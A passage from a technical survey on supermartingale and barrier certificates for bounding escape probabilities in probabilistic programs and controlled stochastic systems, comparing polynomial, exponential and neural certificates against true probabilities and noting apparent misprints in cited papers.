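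| Walk needs over 500 steps | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² | 35 |
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 35 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ | None | 6.8 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.1 |
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 40 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | None | 9.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.8 |
| Hare wins, tortoise starts at 45 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹ | None | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.5 |

The first walk moves up 1 or down 2 with equal probability and stops below 0. The growth rate that balances these moves is the golden ratio, about 1.618, and the resulting bound is within 1 per cent of the true probability. The earlier bound was more than 10²⁰² times too high.

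The other programs have deadlines. In the race, the tortoise moves one unit per round, the hare moves two units or none with equal probability, and the finish is at 100, so the hare must jump at least 50 times before the tortoise arrives. Many runs narrowly avoid the forbidden event and finish with a certificate value not far below 1. This loosens the bound, as it did for the hyperbolic cosine on the 10-step walk. Still, the looseness ratio stays between 4 and 7 while the true probability falls by a factor of almost 200,000.

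The Hoeffding method does much worse in these experiments than on the hand-worked walks, with a ratio of about 34,000 for the race from 40. This is partly because the software splits each pass through a loop into several transitions. The linear certificate has to fall by ε at each transition, so the average decrease from one random move is divided among them.

### Large gains and remaining errors

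A new bound can be far lower than an earlier one and still be loose. For the walk that needs over 500 steps, the best exponential bound is 89 times lower than the earlier bound but still 35 times too high. The largest gain in the results, a factor of 4.4 × 10³²¹³, is for a three-dimensional walk whose coordinates start with a sum of 300 and must never sum to more than 1,000. The published bound is about 10⁻³²³⁰. But for the program as printed, exp(13.86 × (sum − 1,000)) is a valid certificate that gives a bound of about 10⁻⁴²¹³. So the published bound is at least 10⁹⁸⁰ times too high, even though the search should have found something close to the best exponential. Numerical trouble in the solver is a likely cause. The difference doesn't matter in practice, because both bounds are far below the probability of a computer fault.

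Wang and colleagues also compute lower bounds, but for different programs, so none of their benchmarks has both an upper and a lower bound. These lower bounds are on the probability that a program running on unreliable hardware finishes without a fault. Subtracting one from 1 gives an upper bound on the probability of failure, which we can compare with the exact value. One program, an image-search routine, has 15,380 chances to fail, each with probability 10⁻⁷. The published lower bound on success, 0.998463, is correct to all six decimal places. The best earlier bound, 0.994885, gives an upper bound on failure that is 3.3 times the true probability.

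In another program, a random walk starts at 1, has to reach 100, and fails at each step with probability 0.0001. It takes 198 steps on average, so it succeeds with probability about 0.980. The published lower bound, 0.984, is higher than the exact probability, so it can't be right for the program as printed. The experiment may have used a different starting point.

### Later work

Later papers extend these methods to more kinds of question. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) bounds the distribution of all a program's variables, and users can make the bounds as tight as they want. The method could therefore supply reference values for programs that have no formula. Each calculation covers only one fixed input, though, while martingale bounds often cover a range of inputs at once. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties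 in Probabilistic Programming* (2025) uses supermartingales and related processes to bound the probability that a program visits a set of states at most a given number of times.

*Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) studies systems whose probabilities depend on unknown parameters. Mallik and Žikelić treat the parameters as extra state variables that never change, so one polynomial certificate can cover a whole range of parameter values. Their experiments measure running time and the share of parameter values left undecided, which they reduce to between 12.5 and 15 per cent. They don't compare any bound with an exact or simulated probability.

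In one of the paper's worked examples, a position starts between 2 and 3, and the system stops if it falls below 0. The certificate is meant to prove that the position exceeds 90 with probability at most 0.9, whatever actions a controller chooses. As printed, the example allows the controller to add 0.6 at every step. The unknown parameter subtracts at most 0.25 and the noise subtracts 0.25 on average, so the position rises by at least 0.1 per step on average. The certificate's expected value then rises too, which the supermartingale condition forbids. A different certificate, exp(−2.5x), shows that under this controller the position falls below 0 with probability less than 0.01, so it exceeds 90 with probability above 0.99. The claimed bound is therefore below the true probability, so either the model or the certificate must be misprinted.

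## Neural certificates: what training gains and checking loses

The exponential certificates for probabilistic programs work well because someone chose the right family of functions in advance. A neural network makes that choice less important because, with enough neurons, it can approximate a line, an exponential or a narrow peak around an obstacle, and training finds the shape. But a certificate has to meet its conditions at every state, and training uses only a sample of states.

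Neural certificates can therefore be loose for two reasons. The trained function may be far above the true escape probability, or the method that checks it may work only if the function has slack.

### The learner and the verifier

Most methods alternate between a learner and a verifier. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, Abate and colleagues run the loop as follows.

1. The learner trains a network V on sampled states. It penalises unsafe samples where V is below 1, safe samples where V rises in expectation, and high values of V at the start.
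2. The verifier, a solver that reasons exactly about formulas, searches all states for one that breaks a condition.
3. If the verifier finds such a state, the learner adds it to the samples and resumes training. If there is none, V is a valid certificate, and its largest starting value is the bound.

Only the penalty on starting values tightens the bound, and it has a weight of 1, compared with 10 and 100,000 for the other two penalties. Training therefore gives validity far more weight than tightness. The learner can estimate expected values from sampled next states because the verifier uses the exact expression and would catch any error that mattered.

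The verifier needs no safety margin, so any looseness in these certificates comes from the trained function. However, it can only handle small networks, and Mathiesen and colleagues put the limit for solvers of this kind at 20 to 30 neurons in two or three layers.

### A walk that three neurons can follow

The program "repulse" is a random walk that moves up 1 or down 2 with equal probability. It ends at 0 or below and escapes if it exceeds 10. Abate and colleagues plot the best linear certificate and trained networks with 3 and 12 neurons against the true escape probability, which the larger network follows more closely. If the walk stays on whole numbers, we can calculate the best bound each template can give.

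| Certificate | Starting at 5 | Starting at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Line, (x + 1)/12 | 0.5 | 0.917 |
| Three neurons | 0.128 | 0.795 |
| Ten neurons | 0.052 | 0.616 |
| True probability | 0.052 | 0.616 |

The best line gives a bound of 0.5 from position 5, the midpoint between the ends at −1 and 11, just as it did on the earlier walk between 0 and 10.

Each neuron here computes r(z) = max(0, z) for some linear function z of the position, and the network adds up the results. The three-neuron certificate in the table is

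V(x) = (r(x) + 2r(x − 5.5) + 5r(x − 7.6)) / 39.

It is flat below 0 and gets steeper at 5.5 and 7.6. The true probability also climbs faster near the limit. With ten neurons, the network can change slope wherever the true probability does, so it can match that probability exactly at whole numbers. The task is harder for the trained networks because the verifier also checks positions between whole numbers, where the true probability is a step function.

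### Networks against linear certificates

For each program, the table gives the average bound over the successful runs out of ten attempts. One version of the learner estimates expected values from samples, and the other calculates them from the program's code. The last column gives the true probability for the three programs where we can calculate it from the printed code.

| Program | Linear | Network, from samples | Network, from code | True value |
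|---|---|---|---|---|
| persist 2d | None | 0.1026 | 0.1175 | |
| faulty marbles | None | 0.0739 | 0.0649 | |
| faulty unreliable | None | 0.0553 | 0.0536 | |
| faulty regions | None | 0.0473 | 0.0411 | |
| cliff crossing | 0.4546 | 0.0553 | 0.0591 | about 10⁻⁹ |
| repulse100 | 0.0991 | 0.0288 | 0.0268 | about 10⁻¹⁹ |
| repulse100 uniform | 0.0991 | 0.0344 | None | |
| repulse100 2d | 0.0991 | 0.0568 | 0.0541 | |
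| faulty varying | 0.1819 | 0.0864 | 0.0865 | |
| faulty concave | 0.1819 | 0.1399 | 0.1356 | 0.118 |

The neural bounds are clearly tighter than the linear ones, but they are close to the true probability on only one of the three programs where it is known. In "faulty concave", a loop runs on hardware that becomes less reliable partway through. The better neural bound is 15 per cent too high, and the linear bound is 54 per cent too high. The network for this program needed two layers because a single layer of these neurons can only form curves that bend upwards, and the true probability here bends downwards.

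"Repulse100" is the same walk as repulse, but it starts at 10 and has its limit at 100. The network's bound is nearly four times lower than the linear one but still more than 10¹⁷ times too high. Better training could not have closed much of that gap. On whole numbers, each neuron after the first can at most triple the certificate's slope, so the bound from a three-neuron network can't be lower than about 0.012. The golden-ratio exponential is almost exact here, as it was for Wang and colleagues' walk with the same steps.

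Abate and colleagues also tested single-neuron networks on seven simple programs. The networks did slightly worse than the linear method, with bounds 2 to 37 per cent higher when the learner used the code. The linear method took less than half a second on every program, while training and checking a network took between 5 seconds and about 4 minutes.

One of the simple programs, "faulty loop", as printed, has a true failure probability of 0.0198, which is higher than all three published bounds. If its counter starts at 1 instead of 0, the true probability is 0.0178 and the bounds are valid, so the printed code probably has the wrong starting value.

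### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Controllers for robots often have to reach a target as well as avoid danger. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate that proves both with probability at least p. A reach-avoid supermartingale is a continuous function V with four properties:

1. V is at least 0 everywhere.
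2. V is at most 1 on the initial set.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set.
4. Outside the target, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), it falls in expectation by at least some fixed ε > 0 per step.

For p = 0.9, V must rise from 1 to 10 before the system can become unsafe. The maximal inequality limits the probability of this to at most 0.1. The other runs must reach the target, because V can't keep falling by ε without becoming negative. Multiplying V by 1 − p gives an ordinary supermartingale certificate that starts at no more than 1 − p.

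Training a certificate for both safety and reaching the target can prove a higher success probability than training it only for reaching the target. Žikelić and colleagues compared their joint method with one that trains only for reaching the target and then uses whatever safety guarantee the certificate implies. On a pendulum, the joint method proved a success probability of 92.1 per cent and the other 47.9 per cent. On a task with two obstacles, the joint method proved 90.4 per cent and the other failed.

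### The safety margin of a grid check

These certificates have hundreds of neurons, so the verifier checks the expected decrease only at the points of a grid. It covers the states in between with Lipschitz constants, which bound how fast a function can change.

Suppose every state is within τ of a grid point. Let L_V, L_f and L_π be the Lipschitz constants of V, of the system's dynamics and of its controller. Moving from the grid point to a nearby state changes V now by at most L_V τ. It also changes the controller's action, and so the next state, and so the value of V there by at most L_V L_f (L_π + 1) τ. The verifier therefore requires, at every grid point,

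E[V(next state)] < V(x) − τK, where K = L_V (L_f (L_π + 1) + 1).

The margin τK is the cell size times a Lipschitz constant. It adds slack to the certificate at every step, and it can make the verifier reject a function that is valid everywhere.

The margin grows as the required probability approaches 1. V has to rise from at most 1 on the initial set to at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. If the two sets are a distance D apart, then

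L_V ≥ (1/(1 − p) − 1) / D.

For D = 1, this minimum is 9 when p is 0.9, 99 when p is 0.99 and 9,999 when p is 0.9999. At a grid point in the initial set, V is at most 1 and its expected next value can't be negative, so the margin there must be below 1. At p = 0.9999, τ must therefore be below 1/9,999. Covering a unit square at that spacing takes about 50 million grid points, compared with about 40 at p = 0.9.

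The verifier has two other sources of slack. It can't calculate the expected value of a large network's output exactly, so it divides the noise into cells and uses an upper bound on V in each. Finding a network's smallest Lipschitz constant is intractable, so the verifier uses an upper bound on it, usually the product of a bound for each layer.

Training methods favour functions that are easy to check. Žikelić and colleagues penalise networks with large Lipschitz constants, which allows a coarser grid. But a flatter function may be further from the true probability.

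### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) train the network to represent W = ln V, the logarithm of the certificate V. W is at most 0 on the initial set and at least ln(1/(1 − p)) on the unsafe set. Between the two sets, W has to rise by 9.2 at p = 0.9999, where V would have to rise by 9,999. At p = 0.999999, the figures are 13.8 and 999,999.

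The condition at each grid point becomes

ln E[exp(W(next state))] < W_min − τK,

where W_min is a lower limit on W within the cell, and K = L_W L_f (L_π + 1), with L_W the Lipschitz constant of W. Because W_min already covers the whole cell, K no longer needs the extra 1. Converting back to the original scale turns the subtraction into a multiplication, so the expected value of V must stay below exp(W_min) × e^(−τK). The margin is now a percentage of the certificate's value and is small wherever that value is small. Under the old condition, the steepest part of the function sets the margin everywhere.

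Badings and colleagues illustrate the difference with p = 0.9999 and W_min = 5. Their figures fit K = 20 and τ = 0.001.

- Under the old condition, the Lipschitz constant is 20/(1 − p) = 200,000. The expected value of V must be below e⁵ − 0.001 × 200,000 = −51.6, which is impossible for a function that is never negative.
- Under the new condition, it must be below e^(5 − 0.02) = 145.5, only 2 per cent less than e⁵.

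To allow 145.5, the old condition would need τ to be about 0.000015, so the new grid can be more than 60 times coarser in each dimension. A two-dimensional system therefore needs thousands of times fewer grid points. The difference is greatest near the initial set. Where W is 0, the same comparison gives a factor of about 10,000.

Taking the logarithm also makes some good certificates easier to learn. For example, it turns the golden-ratio exponential for repulse100 into a straight line with slope 0.48, which one neuron can represent.

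The paper's second improvement is a tighter bound on Lipschitz constants. In one example, the small network r(4x − y) + 2r(y − x), multiplying the bounds for each layer gives 10, while the new method gives 4. The value 4 is exact because the network equals 4x − y wherever only the first term is active.

### Experiments up to 99.9999 per cent

Badings and colleagues tested success probabilities from 0.8 to 0.999999, with ten runs at each level and a 30-minute limit per run. They counted a level as failed if three or more runs timed out. The table gives average run times in seconds. The baseline is their own version of the earlier method, without either improvement.

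| System | Dimensions | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | Highest level proved by baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 50 | 52 | 51 | 42 | 0.999 |
| Linear system, hard layout | 2 | 109 | 110 | 138 | 175 | None |
| Pendulum | 2 | 71 | 85 | 107 | 137 | 0.8 |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 68 | 94 | 122 | 137 | 0.8 |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 453 | 522 | 509 | 454 | None from 0.9 up |
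| Planar robot | 3 | 319 | 294 | 400 | Failed | None |

The logarithm contributed most at high probability levels. Used alone, it was enough to prove 0.999999 for the linear system, the pendulum and collision avoidance, while the better Lipschitz bounds alone were never enough to prove more than 0.9999. For the hard layout, both were needed to prove more than 0.99.

Dimension is still a problem. In a preliminary test on a four-dimensional system, only five of ten runs proved 0.9999 within 90 minutes.

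### A proved level is not an estimate

These tools take a required probability and try to prove that the system meets it. Žikelić and colleagues ran their algorithm, which returns "Unknown" if it runs out of time, at several required probabilities and reported the highest one it proved. A reported 0.99 is therefore a lower bound, not an estimate. However safe the system is, the reported bound on its failure probability can't be lower than the lowest one tested.

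The pendulum task shows that a proved success probability may be a poor guide to the true one. Žikelić and colleagues proved a success probability of at least 92.1 per cent on this task, and Badings and colleagues later proved at least 99.9999 per cent. The bound on failure fell from 0.079 to 0.000001, a factor of 79,000. The run times suggest that even the new bound may be very loose, because proving a higher probability often takes hardly any longer. On the linear system, proving 0.999999 took slightly less time than proving 0.8. The noise in these models is bounded, so a good controller's true failure probability may be exactly zero, in which case the looseness ratio would be infinite. The published tables give run times and failures but no simulated success rates, which could show how loose the bounds are.

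The factor of 79,000 also can't be attributed entirely to a tighter bound. In both studies the learner adjusts the controller along with the certificate, so part of the improvement may come from a safer controller. Žikelić and colleagues tested this effect with controllers that had received little training. With the controller fixed, the tool failed on all three tasks. When it could change the controller too, it proved 96.7 per cent on the linear system and 80.9 per cent on collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. Anyone measuring looseness should fix the controller first, then compute the bound and the reference value for it.

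A failure to prove a level is just as hard to interpret. Badings and colleagues repeated the test at 0.999999 with controllers from four other training algorithms and two sets of learner settings. One set worked on every pendulum controller but failed on some controllers for other tasks, and the other failed on several pendulum controllers. Some of the failures must therefore be due to the settings rather than the controller.

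Training stops once the conditions hold at the preset level, so it does not improve V elsewhere. This matters when part of the environment changes, as Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) show in *VeRecycle*. If a robot's behaviour becomes unknown in one region, the old certificate still proves a success probability of at least the smaller of its original level and 1 − 1/m, where m ≥ 1 is the lowest value of V in that region. In a simulated building with nine rooms, a certificate that originally proved 0.88 still proved 0.70 after the robot's behaviour in one room became unknown.

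Lutz and colleagues call a certificate tight if V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every room except those where the robot starts and finishes. Only two of the nine tasks had tight certificates. When the changed room was next to the final target, the old certificates guaranteed an average success probability of only 0.24 for the whole route, and further training raised this to 0.40. "Loose" here describes how much of a guarantee survives a change, so these figures don't measure how far the guarantees are from the true probability.

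### Checking with a range for each cell

Mathiesen and colleagues use linear bounds instead of Lipschitz margins. In each cell of the state space, their verifier computes one linear function below the network and one above it. It does the same for the network's value at the next state, then averages the upper function over the noise. The largest gap between that average and the lower function for the current state becomes β, the allowed rise per step.

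With this method, a coarse check can give a larger β, and so a looser bound, instead of failing. Over 10 steps, an overestimate of 0.001 in the worst cell adds 0.01 to the additive bound. The verifier therefore splits the cells that could determine the result, cutting each along the dimension that contributes most to the uncertainty, and drops the others. The learner trains against similar ranges, which favours networks that the verifier can check accurately.

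The table shows the certified safety probabilities for networks with three layers of 128 neurons and for the best polynomials of degree up to 15.

| System | Best polynomial | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 dimensions | 0.999761 | 0.999969 |
| Polynomial, 2 dimensions | 0.681383 | 0.991664 |
| Dubins car, 3 dimensions | None | 0.870272 |

The network's escape bound is about 8 times lower on the linear system and 38 times lower on the polynomial one. The comparison has no reference values, so it can't show how loose the network's bounds are. On the random walk, most of the looseness in the same method's bound came from the additive form, while in Mazouz and colleagues' tests a finer grid made the neural bounds much tighter.

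One shortcut in the method could make a bound too low. When the noise is unbounded, Mathiesen and colleagues set the barrier to 0 outside a bounded region that contains the safe set and a surrounding unsafe area. A run that jumps over the unsafe area in a single step then counts as 0, although it has escaped. This has little effect if the unsafe area is many standard deviations wide, but is worth checking before relying on very small escape bounds.

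### Setting neural bounds beside simulation

The most direct attempt to measure and reduce the gap comes from Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*. They use simulation in training as well as for comparison. The learner runs the system many times from each sampled starting state and records the share of safe runs, s. It then adds the penalty

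max(0, s + V(x) − 1),

which is positive whenever the certified safety probability, 1 − V(x), is below the simulated one. The penalty pulls the bound towards the simulated value, and the verifier still has to confirm the result, so a simulation error can't produce a false proof. This made the bounds up to 47.5 per cent tighter than ordinary training did.

Zhi and colleagues also train a second network that bounds the escape probability from below. Its value stays between 0 and 1, and its expected value grows by at least a fixed factor per step inside the safe set. Because the value can't exceed 1, runs that stay safe forever contribute nothing to the bound in the limit, so the escape probability is at least the starting value. Together, the two networks limit the looseness ratio without a separate reference value. The printed conditions also require the second network's value to be lower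 on unsafe states than at the start, which contradicts the other conditions. The proof doesn't need that requirement, so it is probably a misprint.

The comparison used 10,000 simulated runs from each of 10,000 random starting states on four control tasks, including a pendulum and a pole balanced on a cart. The certified bounds were averaged over the same starting states, so the two sets of figures measure the same thing. However, these averages can't be compared directly with the worst-case bounds in the other studies.

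The simulations also helped explain failed proofs. For the cart and one other task, at a moderate noise level, the tool could not prove that the system was always safe, although none of the simulated runs failed. It succeeded after Zhi and colleagues relaxed the conditions to cover several steps ahead instead of one. At higher noise levels, some simulated runs failed, so no valid proof of complete safety could exist.

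## Ways to tighten a bound and what each costs

Longer training or a higher polynomial degree removes only the looseness that the training or the template caused. On the random walk, no additive bound can go much below 0.13, whatever function it uses, although the true escape probability is 0.0116. To get closer, we have to change the conditions on the certificate, and every change requires more computation or extra assumptions about the noise.

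### A separate function for each step

The additive bound charges the same β at every step because one function has to serve the whole horizon. Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026), in *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, use a separate function B_i for each number i of steps remaining. Every B_i is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 on unsafe states, and inside the safe set

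E[B_(i−1)(next state)] ≤ B_i(x) + β_i.

The escape probability within N steps is then at most

α + β_1 + β_2 + … + β_N,

where α is the largest starting value of B_N. The exact probabilities from the backward recursion meet these conditions with every β_i equal to 0, so a certificate of this form can be exact. For the refrigerator, the table of exact risks is itself such a certificate. It proves 2 per cent, where the best additive bound is 3.

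For the random walk, the upper limit of 0.0178 calculated by hand earlier corresponds to a certificate of this kind. Let B_i(x) be twice the probability that an unstopped walk starting at x is outside the safe set after i steps. Averaging B_(i−1) over the next step gives exactly B_i, so every β_i is 0, and the same symmetry argument shows that B_i is at least 1 on unsafe states. The bound is 1.5 times the true probability only because some escapes overshoot the edge and land where B_i is above 1.

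Letting a certificate depend on time can also avoid a shape that its template fits poorly. In *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2025) give the example of a system that halves its state at each step and adds normal noise with standard deviation 0.05. It starts between 2 and 2.3 and must avoid the band from 1.6 to 1.9. The first step takes it past the band to about 1.15 or lower, nine standard deviations below the band. A polynomial that doesn't change with time must be at least 1 on the band and low just above it, where the system starts. The best escape bounds found this way were 0.994 at degree 3, 0.892 at degree 6 and 0.611 at degree 10. If the certificate starts one step later, the function (x/1.6)^10 has an expected value of at most 0.040 at that point, and this rises by less than 10⁻¹¹ per step. The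 same degree therefore proves a bound of 0.04 over a million steps.

The table gives some of the certified safety probabilities that Mazouz and colleagues report.

| System | Steps | One polynomial | Time | One polynomial per step | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, 1 dimension | 20 | 0.82 (degree 30) | 149 s | 0.90 (degree 6) | 7 s |
| Unstable, 2 dimensions | 20 | 0.19 (degree 24) | 185 s | 0.89 (degree 6) | 24 s |
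| Dubins car, 4 dimensions | 10 | 0.12 (degree 6) | 743 s | 0.87 (degree 4) | 802 s |

These figures are evidence that one method beats the other, but not that either is tight. In the one-dimensional system, each step multiplies the state by 1.05 and adds normal noise with a parameter of 0.01, which could be the variance or the standard deviation. If it is the variance, the worst starting state is outside the safe set at step 20 with probability 0.22, so the true safety probability is at most 0.78, below both certified values. If it is the standard deviation, escape is practically impossible and an escape bound of 0.10 is extremely loose. The paper also certifies a safety probability of 0.99 for a Van der Pol oscillator, but under the equations as printed, the oscillator leaves the permitted region in one step from the corner of its initial set.

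The paper's printed conditions for moving obstacles, its main subject, contain an error. With i steps remaining, they use the obstacle's position at step i instead of step N − i. Without the correction, the certificate covers an obstacle that follows its trajectory in reverse.

This method requires N + 1 functions instead of one. For the Dubins car with quadratic functions, the computation took 345 seconds for 5 steps and 721 seconds for 10. The method also makes the certificate's conditions depend on time, which removes the certificate's original appeal.

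### Letting the rise depend on the state

A cheaper change keeps one function but allows a larger rise where the certificate is already large. The condition inside the safe set becomes

E[B(next state)] ≤ gB(x) + c,

with constants g > 0 and c ≥ 0. If the largest starting value is η, the escape probability within N steps is at most

g^N η + c(1 + g + g² + … + g^(N−1)).

This is the result of applying "multiply by g and add c" to η, N times. Setting g to 1 recovers the additive bound. If g is below 1 − c, the formula needs 1 − c in place of g, because otherwise the value 1 on an escaped run would shrink before the horizon and the escape would be undercounted. With that substitution the bound simplifies to

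1 − (1 − η)(1 − c)^N.

Santoyo and colleagues derive the bounds for *g* at or below 1 from Kushner's work and point out that they are never worse than the additive bound. For small risks, though, they are hardly better. Expanding the formula shows that a *g* below 1 can lower an additive bound *a* by at most *a*²/2, so a bound of 0.1 can't fall below 0.095.

The larger gains come from setting g above 1, as with the hyperbolic cosine that gave 0.0615 on the random walk. When c is 0, the smallest function that meets the conditions is the average of g^(−τ), where τ is the step at which a run escapes and runs that never escape count as 0. The best bound for a given g is therefore the average of g^(N−τ). For the walk, the lowest such bound over all g is about 0.04 after the overshoot correction.

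| Rule for counting time | Lowest possible bound | Bound found by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Constant allowance per step | about 0.13 | 0.151 |
| Growth factor, no constant | about 0.04 | 0.0615 |
| Separate function for each step | 0.0116 | 0.0178 |

A growth factor alone doesn't always tighten the bound. For the refrigerator over three hours, the best value, g = 2, gives a bound of 0.040, which is worse than the additive rule's 0.030. Allowing both g and c avoids this because the additive rule is then one of the options.

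The condition multiplies the unknown g by the unknown B, so the joint search is no longer convex. Santoyo and colleagues instead try a range of fixed values for g and solve one convex SOS program for each. Exponential certificates also need noise whose exponential has a finite average, which holds for normal or bounded noise but fails for noise with heavier tails.

### Requiring the decrease over several steps

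Sometimes a function decreases over a few steps but not at every step. Suppose a system replaces the pair (x₁, x₂) with (2x₂, 0.1x₁) at each step. The sum of squares x₁² + x₂² can quadruple in one step, but after two steps it is always 4 per cent of its original value.

The *k*-inductive certificates that Oumer and colleagues extend make use of this. In their basic form, B may rise by up to c in expectation in a single step, but must not rise over k steps. To get a bound for an unlimited horizon, split the steps into k groups, so that with k = 2 one group holds the even steps and the other the odd ones. Within each group, B is a supermartingale. Its expected starting value is at most η in the group that begins at step 0, η + c in the next, and so on. Applying the maximal inequality to each group and adding up the results gives

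escape probability ≤ kη + ck(k − 1)/2.

The rule multiplies the starting value η by k, so it helps only if the weaker condition lowers η by more than that factor or makes a certificate possible. The solver also has to handle the dynamics composed k times, which raises the degree of every polynomial in a nonlinear system. A better template is often the easier remedy. In the example, x₁² + 4x₂² never rises in a single step, so it avoids the factor of 2.

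Oumer and colleagues also propose a chain of functions that take over from one another in the early steps, with only the last required to be a supermartingale. Mazouz and colleagues point out that the chain's bound adds up separate probabilities, which introduces slack, and that its conditions multiply unknowns together. In their tests on the two-dimensional unstable system, the chain certified a probability of 0.34 over 20 steps, compared with 0.89 for one function per step.

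### Using limits on the size of a step

A bound that uses only the mean and variance of the noise must hold even when the noise has rare large jumps. If the designer knows the largest possible jump, a concentration inequality can give a tighter bound. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) uses Freedman's inequality.

Let h be a function that is non-negative on the safe set and negative outside it, such as the distance to an obstacle. Suppose that h falls by at most c per step on average, that it never lands more than δ below its expected value, and that its variance in one step is at most σ². Write

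λ = (h(x_0) − cN)/δ and v = Nσ²/δ².

If λ is at least 0, the escape probability within N steps is at most

(v/(λ + v))^(λ+v) × e^λ.

The proof of Freedman's bound builds an exponential supermartingale from h, so it provides a growth certificate without a search. The bound also holds when h has no upper limit. The older method applies Ville's inequality to h, which requires an upper limit H and gives the bound 1 − (h(x_0) − cN)/H. With H = 10, δ = 1, σ = 0.1, 100 steps and h(x_0) − cN = 5, the older bound is 0.5 and Freedman's is 0.003.

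Cosner and colleagues prove that their bound is at least as tight as the older one when h(x_0) − cN is at least Nσ²/δ and at most H − 2.6δ.

Normal noise has no largest jump, so the method doesn't apply to the random walk as it stands. The table uses two versions with bounded steps, again starting at 0.25 with a horizon of 10. One moves 0.1 up or down at every step. The other does so with probability 0.09 and otherwise stays still.

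| Method | Moves at every step | Moves 9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.0117 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Flat-bottomed barrier | 0.151 | 0.016 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| Freedman's inequality | 0.101 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Best exponential certificate | 0.042 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Freedman's inequality works best when the variance is much smaller than the square of the largest jump. When every step is as large as it can be, Hoeffding's inequality is tighter because it uses both an upper and a lower limit on each step. An exponential fitted to the full distribution gives a tighter bound than either, so concentration inequalities are most useful to someone who knows only the variance and the largest jump.

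Cosner and colleagues compared their bound with simulations of a system that multiplies its state by 0.99 at each step and adds noise between −1 and 1. They simulated up to 400 steps, with 1,000 runs each for uniform, truncated normal and two-valued noise. The bound, in a version for enlarged safe sets, stayed above the simulated frequencies and was far more informative than a worst-case analysis, but they say it isn't necessarily tight. They also applied the method to a model of a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle, with 5,000 simulated runs. The older method can't handle that case because distance from the obstacle has no upper limit.

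### Repairing an approximate escape probability

We can compute or learn an estimate of the escape probability and correct it into a valid certificate, instead of searching a template. We set the estimate to 1 on unsafe states and raise negative values to 0. For each step i, we then define β_i as the largest amount by which the expected next value exceeds the current one. The time-dependent bound then applies directly.

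Correcting an error with β_i can loosen the bound more than necessary. Suppose a learner rounds 0.119 up to 0.12, puts the two-hour risk of a slightly warm refrigerator at 0.10 instead of 0.11, and gets every other refrigerator risk right. The correction sets β_2 to 0.01, which raises the three-hour bound from 0.02 to 0.03. But a refrigerator that starts on target has only a 0.1 probability of being slightly warm an hour later, so the error justifies only a tenth of that increase. Raising the faulty estimate to 0.11 instead restores the bound of 0.02. It is therefore better to raise estimates locally where possible and use β_i only for the errors that remain.

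If the estimate is within e of the truth at every state and step, the repaired bound is at most (2N + 1)e above the true probability. Getting within 10 per cent of the random walk's 0.0116 would require an e of about 0.00006. Learners rarely reach that accuracy at every state, and finding the largest β_i still requires a verifier.

Reinforcement learning already produces value functions, which estimate the total reward a controller can expect from each state, with later rewards discounted. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) proves that with suitable rewards, subtracting a value function from a constant gives a certificate that the system meets its requirement with probability 1. The paper tests eight requirements on a slippery 20-by-20 grid world. The certificates were valid for every controller whose success probability PRISM computed as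 1, and for no others. The paper computes the value functions exactly on this finite model and leaves learned ones on continuous systems to future work.

That theorem gives no bound below 1 on the escape probability, but a different reward gives one. If the learner receives a reward of 1 only at the first escape, at time τ, and the discount factor is 1/g, the value function is the average of g^(−τ). This is the best growth certificate for that g. A learned value function would still need checking, but existing reinforcement learning software could supply the starting point.

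### What the completeness theorems promise

A proof rule is complete if every true statement of the relevant kind has a certificate. For escape over an unlimited horizon, completeness is easy to show, because the exact escape probability is itself a certificate. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy extend completeness to requirements that don't depend on any finite initial stretch of a run, such as visiting a region infinitely often. They show that there is always a set of states such that runs that stay in it forever meet the requirement with probability 1. The set can be chosen so that the probability of staying in it forever is as close as desired to the probability of meeting the requirement, or equal to it if the system has finitely many states.

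Their example of "as close as desired" is a gambler who starts with 10 units and wins each one-unit bet with probability 0.51. Her probability of eventual ruin is 0.6703. A certificate that doesn't count ruin after she reaches 50 units gives a lower bound of 0.62. Raising the limit to 100 units gives 0.66, and raising it to 200 gives 0.6702.

The 2025 result also needs a complete rule for proving that something happens with probability 1, which it does not provide. Abate, Ichtchenko and colleagues (2026) provide one for systems whose states can be listed one by one, such as programs with integer variables. They split each requirement into separate proofs that the system eventually enters certain regions it never leaves, then apply rules already known to be complete for such proofs. The resulting certificates are exact for requirements met with probability 1 and arbitrarily close for the rest.

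These theorems guarantee that a function exists, but a computer still has to find it within a chosen template. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy applied their own polynomial search to the probability that a gambler with 50 units reaches 100 before falling below 10. The gambler's ruin formula gives the true value as 0.828.

| Degree | Lower limit | Upper limit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.610 | 1.000 | 5 s |
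| 3 | 0.709 | 0.974 | 7 s |
| 4 | 0.776 | 0.908 | 12 s |
| 5 | 0.807 | 0.880 | 59 s |
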